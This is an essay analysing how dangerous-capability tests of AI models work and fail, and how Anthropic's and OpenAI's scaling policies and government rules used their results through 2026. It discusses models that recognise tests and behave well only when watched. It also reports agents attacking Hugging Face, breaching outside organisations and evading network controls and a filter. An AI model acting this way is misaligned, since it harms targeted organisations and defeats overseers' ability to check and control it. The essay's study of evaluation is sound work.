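No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, but drug trials and bridge inspections can't provide certainty either. Barnett and Thiergart make the stronger claim that a model's failure on a test is not, by itself, strong evidence that it lacks the ability. That seems too pessimistic for weak models. A model that can't write a working ten-line program, even after several teams have tried to help it, is not a realistic threat to a bank's computer systems.

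The GPT-4 Turbo case supports them less than it first appears to, because although the original testers had missed a great deal, other people could discover this by trying. The 5% result would probably have failed METR's elicitation check, which tests whether another team could easily do better. By contrast, METR's own extra tools and prompts had added little to GPT-4's score on other tasks. The error from poor elicitation therefore varies greatly, and evaluators can get some idea of its size by having a second team try. That team can't try methods that nobody has invented yet, so a test that a model fails may need repeating when methods improve.

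The second assumption causes more trouble, even for misuse. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model needs the tested skill to help with the real thing. If SecureBio's scientists are right that basic laboratory skills are enough for the simplest route to misuse, a model could fail hard virology questions and still give an attacker useful help with a simpler plan.

Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption looks no safer after the events of 2026. AISI's evaluators were competent and were looking for dangerous behaviour, but they did not foresee that their agents would act against outsiders.

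Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. This would require few resources, and both sceptics of AI risk and people worried about it could support it. Peppin and colleagues, who doubt the biological threat model, would presumably want companies to defend it in writing.

Barnett and Thiergart also propose that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability", but they say that nobody can currently justify several of them, including the gap between warning signs and danger. A regulator who accepted both points would have to halt work on such systems at once, whatever the test results. That may be the right policy, but it follows mainly from a view about who should bear the burden of proof.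 Someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can support the disclosure and reject the halt.

### Whether anyone can check the results

Reliability means that a test gives the same result when somebody repeats it. An unreliable test cannot measure anything well, but a reliable test can still be invalid, like a bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much.

AI test results can depend on details that seem irrelevant. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the test's format, such as whether the questions are multiple choice. Nobody can predict the gap from results in one format. If a policy required a score of 90%, the same model might pass in one format and fail in another.

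An uncertainty range would reveal some of this variation, but only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare results. Such ranges are more important when samples are small, as they often have been in dangerous-capability tests. For example, the interval that Active Site published shows outsiders which effects its trial could not rule out.

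AI companies run many of the most important tests themselves, on models they want to sell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI's framework 25% for outside validation of its threat models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, and the assessment distinguishes consulting outsiders during the process from having them validate the final result. Even an honest company can stop looking for flaws once its model has passed.

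Pressure to pass a test can also make it a less reliable measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes how scores can improve while the ability or safety they are meant to measure remains uncertain. It connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For instance, a developer that retrains a model until it refuses every question in a test set may have taught it little about requests outside that set.

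Outside testing is an obvious remedy, but testers often get limited access to the model, little information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The paper therefore defines three levels of access, from sending prompts to a model while knowing very little about it to examining its internal workings with comprehensive information.

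Replication also costs money. According to Weidinger and colleagues, running the public benchmark collection HELM once on 30 models in 2022 took 20,000 hours of processor time and cost $38,000 in fees, even though two companies waived their charges.

Outsiders have made a difference when they have had access. SecureBio and RAND, for example, could revise the interpretation of Active Site's trial because they had its records, but such cases are exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared with help from over 100 experts, notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited and that no standardised external audits exist.

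### When a model recognises the test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real-world deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists this among the problems that erode trust in some assessments.

If a model behaves differently under test, how much that weakens the evidence depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims by how well they hold up in that case.

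| Claim | Example | If the model behaves differently under test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can do this | Still holds for the conditions of the test |
| Upper bound | The model does this no more often in use than in the test | Holds if the test makes the behaviour more likely than ordinary use does |
| Prevalence | The model does this in 5% of cases | Becomes weaker |
| Threshold | The model does this in fewer than 10% of cases | Can turn out to be false |

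If a model misbehaves in 5% of tests but behaves well whenever it detects a test, its rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use could be well above a limit of 10%. Vishwarupe and colleagues add that for some tasks nobody can estimate the difference between the two rates, because those tasks occur only in tests.

Test recognition therefore weakens reassuring results far more than alarming ones. When Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network, it showed that it could do so, whether or not it recognised the simulation. The British government's statement in December 2025 that no tested model had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour is much easier to doubt, because a model that recognised the tests might have behaved well for that reason, although this may not have happened.

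### Errors in both directions

Tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap." The known errors include tests that overstate risk and tests that understate it, though critics often cite the gap without saying which they mean.

| Source of error | Apparent danger | Example |
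|---|---|---|
| Poor tools or prompts | Too low | GPT-4 Turbo's 5%, which rose to 71% |
| A route to harm that nobody considered | Too low | Tests built for novices, if the model mainly helps experts |
| The model recognises the test and holds back | Too low | Good behaviour that doesn't last after release |
| The test supplies what an attacker lacks | Too high | Active Site's ready-made laboratory |
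| Nobody defends the target | Too high | AISI's simulated company network |
| The model has memorised the answers | Too high | Questions from the public web |
| Too few participants or attempts | Either | One lucky or unlucky success in a small trial |

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* concentrates on errors that make tests understate danger. Peppin and colleagues worry more about tests that overstate it, and ask for clear controls and realistic conditions instead of mandatory tests that lack a sound theoretical basis. Both concerns are valid for particular tests. The two kinds of error cannot be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows their sizes and they affect different conclusions.

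A test that sets an upper bound can be quite unrealistic and still work, as long as it is easier than the real task. Someone who can't lift 50 kilograms in a gym, with good equipment and a coach, won't carry 100 kilograms up a mountain. In the same way, a developer can use virology questions to clear a weak model without claiming that they resemble an attack. The developer must still assume that the model tried its best and that an attack requires the skill being tested.

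Forecasting harm takes much more information than a capability test provides. To estimate how many attacks a model would cause, an analyst needs to know how many people would try, whether they could get materials, how often the model would mislead them and whether the police would catch them first.

One objection to these tests is that a model may answer questions about weapons correctly without being able to help anyone build one. This objection is strong only when a model passes, so it gained force as models began to pass the question sets.

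Safety margins offer some protection against errors that hide danger, but only if the margin is larger than the error. Better tools multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score by 14. Anthropic's early policy had a sixfold margin, but this was in computing power rather than test scores, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Nobody has a good way to convert one into the other, which makes it hard to say how large a margin is enough.

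Trials with human participants address the construct problem most directly, since they measure what people achieve with the model's help, but they are slow. By the time Active Site published its results, developers had released more capable models. A company that relied on such trials would often have to decide whether to release a model before the latest trial was complete.

Wallach and colleagues say that high-stakes uses of measurements require stronger evidence, but concede that there is no definitive answer to how valid a measurement must be. For dangerous-capability tests, this advice can support opposite policies. Peppin and colleagues would require stronger evidence before a government imposes tests or restrictions, while Barnett and Thiergart would require it before a developer relies on a test to call its model safe. A better test would reduce the number of cases in which they disagree.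 In the remaining cases, a developer or a government has to decide, preferably before it sees the score, whether it would rather risk imposing unnecessary restrictions or treating a dangerous model as safe.

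## The reasoning behind if-then commitments and how companies kept them

Developers usually make that choice in advance through an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, they will have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) consist largely of such promises. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. METR, which had been advising several parties on the idea, set out the general case a week later. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). The companies use different names for them, so the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) calls them all "frontier safety policies".

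### What each side expects to get

METR reasoned that a promise about test results should suit both sides of the argument about AI risk. If dangerous capabilities appear, the developer stops until its safeguards catch up. Otherwise, it carries on. Karnofsky wrote that someone who thinks a model could soon coach a novice through making a weapon would expect the promise to require important safeguards soon, while someone who thinks this is very far off, or will never happen, would expect it to require little more than running some tests. The two can therefore agree on the promise without first settling their argument.

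Karnofsky also expected the promises to help with planning. A company that thinks its models will reach the dangerous level in two years can work out how many security staff it needs to hire now. If it can release a powerful model only with strong safeguards, it also has a commercial reason to get good at building them.

METR wanted every policy to cover five things. The right-hand column applies them to the biological weapons example, using suggestions from METR and Karnofsky.

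| Component | What the developer sets out | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which observations would show that further scaling is, or might be, unsafe | The model could guide a would-be terrorist through the work |
| Protections | Which safeguards would contain the risk | No user, including staff, can get such help, and terrorists can't steal the model |
| Evaluation | How it will catch early warning signs | Regular tests, with the alarm set below the dangerous level |
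| Response | Whether it will pause if it can't improve its protections quickly | Without the first safeguard, no use of the model; without the second, no further models of this kind |
| Accountability | How outsiders can check that it complies, and how it will avoid rushed changes to the policy | The board hears about key decisions and outside auditors review them |

For some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought adequate protections might require major scientific advances. A policy might then commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

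A cautious company that paused could fall behind careless ones. METR therefore suggested an escape clause, under which a developer might continue if it believed that its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent this, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own scaling was no longer safe. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that nobody would need the clause soon, because the few companies likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in such commitments. He also wrote that nobody should expect voluntary promises, in the long run, to stop companies from "racing toward large commercial opportunities".

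### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the compromise is attractive and what it depends on. Suppose that a model with the dangerous capability would do 1,000 units of harm, and that safeguards costing 100 units would prevent all of it. A, who is worried, thinks there is a 60% chance that the model has the capability, while B, a sceptic, puts the chance at 3%.

Someone who assigns probability p to the capability values safeguards that are always in place at 1,000p − 100. That is +500 for A and −70 for B, so they disagree. Suppose instead that a perfect test exists and the developer pays for safeguards only if the test finds the capability. This rule is worth 900p, which is +540 for A and +27 for B. Both accept it, and A prefers it to constant safeguards because it saves money when the model lacks the capability.

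Real tests make mistakes. If a test misses a share m of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for a share f of harmless ones, the conditional rule is worth

900p(1 − m) − 100f(1 − p)

Even if the test never misses a dangerous model, B withdraws once false alarms exceed about 28%, because B expects many needless safeguards. A goes back to preferring unconditional safeguards once misses exceed about 7%, even if the test never raises a false alarm.

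Few tests are likely to be that accurate. Neither of the illustrative tests satisfies both people. The question set passes 95% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones, and the laboratory trial passes 80% of capable models and 2% of incapable ones.

| Rule | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguards in every case | +500 | −70 |
| Safeguards after a perfect test | +540 | +27 |
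| Safeguards after the question set | +489 | −33 |
| Safeguards after the laboratory trial | +431 | +20 |

B rejects the question set because of its false alarms but is content with the laboratory trial. A would rather have the safeguards at once than risk missing one dangerous model in five, but might still settle for the trial because 431 is much better than nothing and B may have the power to block anything stricter. So for worried people, the case for if-then commitments relied partly on a guess about what governments and companies would accept.

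The example also assumes that A and B agree about the stakes. If B thought that the safeguards would prevent only 80 units of harm, B would reject them even after a perfect test found the capability. And it assumes that the test gives a clear answer, since an uninformative result would leave A at 60% and B at 3%. METR warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms.

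### Objections in 2023

Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, called responsible scaling policies "risk management done wrong". He argued that other industries first set a limit on how likely a harm of a given size can be and then show that their precautions keep the risk below it, whereas AI companies were naming capabilities and safeguards without saying how much risk would remain. He also objected that METR's general framework allowed for ambitious commitments while the companies' own policies could be weak, so defenders could answer criticism of the policies by pointing to the framework. Karnofsky had described the policies as a robustly good compromise between people with different views, but Campos replied that the strong opposition to them already showed otherwise.

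Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea, conceded to critics in October 2023 that even very good policies would not remove the risk and that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause would reduce it further. But such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, so he didn't want it to be the only option. He also expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought the opposite. METR revised its own statement the same month, after readers worried that it was presenting the policies as a good substitute for regulation.

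Christiano's answer only partly addresses Campos's objection. A company can hardly promise to keep the chance of a pandemic below one in a million if nobody can calculate that chance, and the evidence on biological weapons suggests that nobody can. A capability threshold is easier to test, but it doesn't show how much risk the company has decided to accept.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that people calling for a pause lacked a coherent policy and that good responsible scaling policies were a necessary first step. When a critic complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would actually pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this exchange at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) because Anthropic had by then changed the conditions.

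### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

Anthropic's first policy set safeguards for each of a series of AI Safety Levels. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build a more capable model but could not make it safe under the policy. Anthropic might loosen these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

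The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This was close to METR's escape clause, but Anthropic put it in a footnote, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

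The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the main changes.

| | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No promise to pause |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic's own commitment | A recommendation to the whole industry |
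| Protection against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| First new threshold for automating AI research | Could do all the work of a junior remote researcher | Could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Public reporting | System cards for individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

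Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they cost about the same and it has strong evidence that they are more effective.

The escape clause had already made every earlier promise conditional, but Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting point changed. The company used to begin with strict safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if others were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Its higher threshold for AI research also removes an obligation. Under the old policy, if a model could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative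 case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by 8 July, the fourth revision in less than five months.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and, by his own account, began pushing for the change the next month. When Anthropic published version 3.0, he explained his reasons in detail, and several of them concern tests.

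Karnofsky's main point was the grey zone, the gap between being unable to show that a risk is low and being able to convince others that it is high. METR's escape clause had assumed that a company would one day recognise unacceptable danger, say so and set off a political response. But Anthropic was still in the grey zone on biological weapons risk nine months after it adopted ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky wrote that the original language had overestimated how well capability tests would inform the world about the risks, underestimated the grey zone, or overestimated politicians' willingness to assume that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe. He allowed that it might have done all three.

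A company that pauses in the grey zone can't explain its decision to doubters. Karnofsky expected that people would mostly see such a pause as crying wolf and that rivals would use the time to recruit and raise money. He allowed that a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation, but he doubted that anyone could specify that situation in advance.

The old policy also put pressure on the people judging the tests. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and people in the company generally understood those thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection so quickly without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it so much that the effect was similar. Declaring a threshold crossed would therefore have greatly damaged the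 company. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

This is a strong argument, and it applies to every company that both sets a threshold and judges whether it has crossed it. In the worked example, if the safeguards cost 900 instead of 100, B withdraws once false alarms exceed about 0.3%, and even A would rather have no rule once they exceed about 17%. An inaccurate test can therefore justify an inexpensive precaution, but it can't get people with such different beliefs to agree to a very expensive one.

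Anthropic's record fits this fairly well. It kept the commitment when the then-part was ASL-3, which took a lot of work but did not stop the company from releasing models. Karnofsky credits the policy with much of that work. Making a model hard to trick into giving dangerous help required many departments to cooperate, and he thinks they would not have done so without a public goal. He is less sure this was the best use of so much effort. Anthropic later dropped the commitment to the next level before any test had triggered it.

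Competition adds a separate difficulty, because a company that stops may prevent little of the harm if its rivals are about equally close to a dangerous model. In the example, suppose rivals would cause most of the 1,000 units of harm anyway, so one company's safeguards would prevent only 80. Giving up 100 for those safeguards would then not be worthwhile, even for someone certain of the danger. Anthropic relies on this argument. Mowshowitz quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The argument is sound if the rivals would in fact go ahead, but each of them can make the same argument.

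### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed that pausing would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, but that would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred an open admission to either option. But they also thought that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might weaken their own policies without adding any of the new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and the policy requires outside review of its risk reports only under narrow conditions.

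They add that if companies can't stop because their competitors would continue, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that would bind all of them.

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to be open about the change, but says that it broke promises on which people had relied. Every version of the policy allowed for revisions, which supports the company, but what its employees told people supports Mowshowitz. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of Anthropic within the AI safety community, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to abandon it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be. He included himself among those who had shown poor judgement, but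 thought the new policy was better.

The old promise probably affected people's decisions. Thomas accepted that it had played some role in recruiting staff who cared about safety, though he thought the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, which stood at about 0% by April 2026.

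In his defence, Karnofsky says he never saw the policies as a way to bring about a voluntary pause. He says they were meant to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to create common knowledge about the risks. This is compatible with METR's 2023 text, which has an escape clause and calls voluntary commitments insufficient. But the same text lists a developer's readiness to pause among the five components, so readers who took this seriously had not misread it.

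Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment causes alarm. With a threshold, outsiders at least know when to ask the company what it intends to do.

### Did the plan fail?

Habryka drew a much broader conclusion from version 3.0. Around 2023, he wrote, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow development directly and asking for conditional promises. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and money went into conditional promises, with evaluators such as METR working on the "if" half and people inside companies and governments working on the "then" half. In his view, no company or country had really signed up, the few that tried something similar regretted it, and nobody had built capability tests clear enough to trigger a policy. He concluded that "If-then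 commitments are dead" and that people should reconsider whether to work on them.

Karnofsky agreed that some of the founding hopes now looked untenable, but he thought the events counted even more heavily against the alternative of campaigning for an immediate pause, because political support for slowing AI down in any form had been weaker than he hoped. By contrast, testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behaved and shaped some of the laws that had passed. He also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have lost years of useful safety research and prevented almost no catastrophic risk, because the models of that time were not dangerous enough.

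Habryka answered that he had not been talking about a pause in 2023 but about measures that take effect without waiting for a test result, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI or a moratorium on new data centres. He and Karnofsky disagreed about which plan had done better partly because they classified existing laws differently. Karnofsky saw significant elements of the RSP approach in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, while Habryka thought the EU's AI Act was closer to direct regulation because it imposes duties on developers at once.

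Beth Barnes, who founded METR, replied instead about its purpose, which she described as keeping an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. METR tries to answer, year after year, how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and it aims "to explain not persuade". She thought this had been its broad aim throughout, but said she would not be very surprised to find that she had once put more emphasis on conditional commitments. AXRP's interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) supports her recollection reasonably well. In it, she described METR's work as mostly threat modelling and evaluation, together with policy work on which safeguards should follow from which results.

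If METR's tests are useful as information, they still have value when a company abandons the action it promised to take in response to the results. METR's time-horizon measurements, for example, don't depend on any company's promise to pause. This answers Habryka's suggestion that the evaluators' work had lost its point, but not his complaint about the commitments.

He is right that the plan did not produce a capability result that reliably stops a company, which many supporters wanted. But he overstates the failure when he says that there were no "thens", because Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards were one. It is harder to judge whether direct regulation would have done better. In the worked example, unconditional safeguards are worth 500, and a conditional rule with the laboratory trial is worth 431. A should therefore campaign for unconditional safeguards only if the chance of getting them is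 not much lower than the chance that companies will adopt and keep a conditional rule. Habryka and Karnofsky differ mainly about those two chances, and events have shown only that companies were less likely to adopt and keep a conditional rule than METR hoped.

### OpenAI's thresholds and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a trial version from late 2023, rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. As Karnofsky quotes it, the company could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. Karnofsky read the critical level as a trigger for pausing development.

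The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept High and Critical as the levels that create obligations. A model at High needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needed them during development. This made the requirement depend on the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, whereas the earlier version had a simpler rule for when to stop. OpenAI also added its own escape clause, under which it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

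In February 2026 OpenAI for the first time treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for hacking. On 7 August, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical and had paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, with wider access to follow. Only a small group of testers could use its full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

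The release does not necessarily conflict with either framework. Under the 2023 version, safeguards could in principle lower a critical model's risk to medium, and under the later version they only have to be adequate. It is less clear whether further development complied. OpenAI was soon preparing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and refusals that stop customers give little protection inside the company, where staff can switch them off. The 2023 version allowed this work only if the company's internal controls had brought the risk down to high, and OpenAI itself judges whether they had.

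The if-then part worked to some extent, since OpenAI declared that its model had crossed the highest threshold and restricted access to it. Karnofsky had feared that companies would avoid such declarations if they then had to pause. OpenAI released the model two days after its declaration, so this is weak evidence that a company would make one that required a pause.

### What actually stopped work in 2026

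Companies did pause in the summer and autumn of 2026, a few months after Anthropic dropped its promise to do so. Most of the pauses followed something an agent had already done.

| Date announced or reported | What the company stopped | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls | A capability assessment, which could not rule out the Critical level |
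| 18 August | OpenAI: training its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic: external hacking evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Apparently its models' breaches of outside organisations |
| By 25 September | OpenAI: all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent that evaded network controls on 20 September |
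| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope |

The cause of OpenAI's September pause is uncertain. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, described an agent in a training run that got past a filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. Both accounts link the pause to an incident rather than a test result. Mark Zuckerberg also said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, which could have come from test results, incidents or both.

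Only the first of the five looks much like the mechanism METR had proposed, in which a capability result leads a developer to hold back work until its protections improve. Even that case came less than a month after OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which may well have made the company more cautious about the result.

A test did stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it tested propensity rather than capability. The early policies were mostly about capability, partly because people could agree on a capability result without agreeing about whether AI systems would misbehave. By September 2026 OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave, so it no longer needed anyone to accept the older argument about power-seeking before it treated a propensity result as a reason to stop.

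Using incidents as evidence avoids part of the grey-zone problem. If an agent has just broken into another company's systems, nobody has to infer from a score that it might. But a policy that waits for incidents offers little protection against biological weapons, because the first clear evidence might be an attack.

The pauses were also short or partial, and they don't refute Karnofsky's prediction that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Several weeks without some of its training environments probably doesn't qualify. OpenAI's September pause covers more and has no fixed end. The company said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

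## What governments accepted and what they did with the results

OpenAI will decide when its September pause ends. Governments could make such decisions instead, using the results of dangerous-capability tests. A government can accept these tests to different degrees. It can pay for them, require companies to run them or to publish a testing policy, or set in advance what must follow from a bad result. By December 2026 many governments had paid for tests and some had imposed requirements, but none appears to have passed a law under which a particular result stops a model.

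### Paying for tests

Britain launched AISI at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which is close to how Beth Barnes describes METR's purpose. By February 2024 it had two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026).

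AISI has no power over companies, though a body doesn't need such power to reduce surprise. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that AISI's tests were early warnings of potential harm, that they would not mark a system as safe or unsafe, and that developers would still decide what to release. AISI has said, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, that the science is "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certificates. In October 2026, AISI repeated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

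This caution fits the evidence on validity, since a certificate based on a test that can't rule out danger would mislead people. But it also means a worrying result changes nothing unless the developer or a minister acts on it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in April 2026 that AISI had tested over 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He described its role as informing government decisions and suggesting mitigations to companies.

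AISI also depends on developers for access. Developers had agreed at Bletchley to submit new models, but by May 2024 a parliamentary committee was worried about reports that AISI could not get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee wanted the next government to name developers who refused, WiredGov reported. That government promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a legal basis for AISI (Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). More than two years after the committee's report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri found that AISI still had no legal power to make a company share a model.

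The United States also set up an AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Although the leading AI companies are American, the center has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

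### Requiring tests or published policies

Several governments have gone further and asked companies to test their models, or at least to publicly explain how they test them. The main documents differ most in the consequences they set for a bad result.

| Text | What companies do about tests | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (October 2023) | Developers of the largest models report the results of "red-team testing", or attempts to find dangerous flaws, to the government | Nothing specified |
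| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Companies set thresholds for intolerable risk and assess whether their models breach them | In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Signatories evaluate models for listed dangers and set their own criteria for acceptable risk | They proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish how they assess "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises |

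President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. While it was in force, the government could learn about a bad result but had no rule for what to do next. The Seoul commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit, do contain such a rule, but they are voluntary, and each company decides which risks it considers intolerable.

The European code has more force because companies can follow it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. Of the four texts, the code comes closest to giving a public authority the power to act on a dangerous capability, but neither the code nor the Act sets a score at which the Commission must act.

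SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law. The law's effect depends largely on enforcement, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements it will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

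New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that modelled it on California's law, which contains no such ban. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 under SB 315, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to these rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified the gap this law addresses, which is that outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow their own frameworks. A compliance audit can show that a company broke its own rules, but a company with weak rules could pass.

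In every text that provides for holding a model back, the company chooses the threshold. Governments may have had no better threshold to offer. METR had admitted in 2023 that it could not yet defend a general rule for which scores should require which precautions, and legislators would have found it no easier. Companies also had an interest in keeping the choice to themselves. Either reason could have led to the same laws, so the laws are not evidence of which mattered more.

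### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview shows well how test results affect governments, because its results were alarming and one set came from a public body. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability, and AISI found that it could take over a simulated company network. The model drew sustained attention that month from Wall Street and government officials, according to Biswas in *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

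On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under the order, the framework does not authorise compulsory licences, permits or clearance before release.

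This was a notable step towards testing for an administration that had scrapped the previous reporting rule. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was part of the reason. It also doesn't show whether officials were more impressed by AISI's result, Anthropic's own tests or the company's decision to withhold the model.

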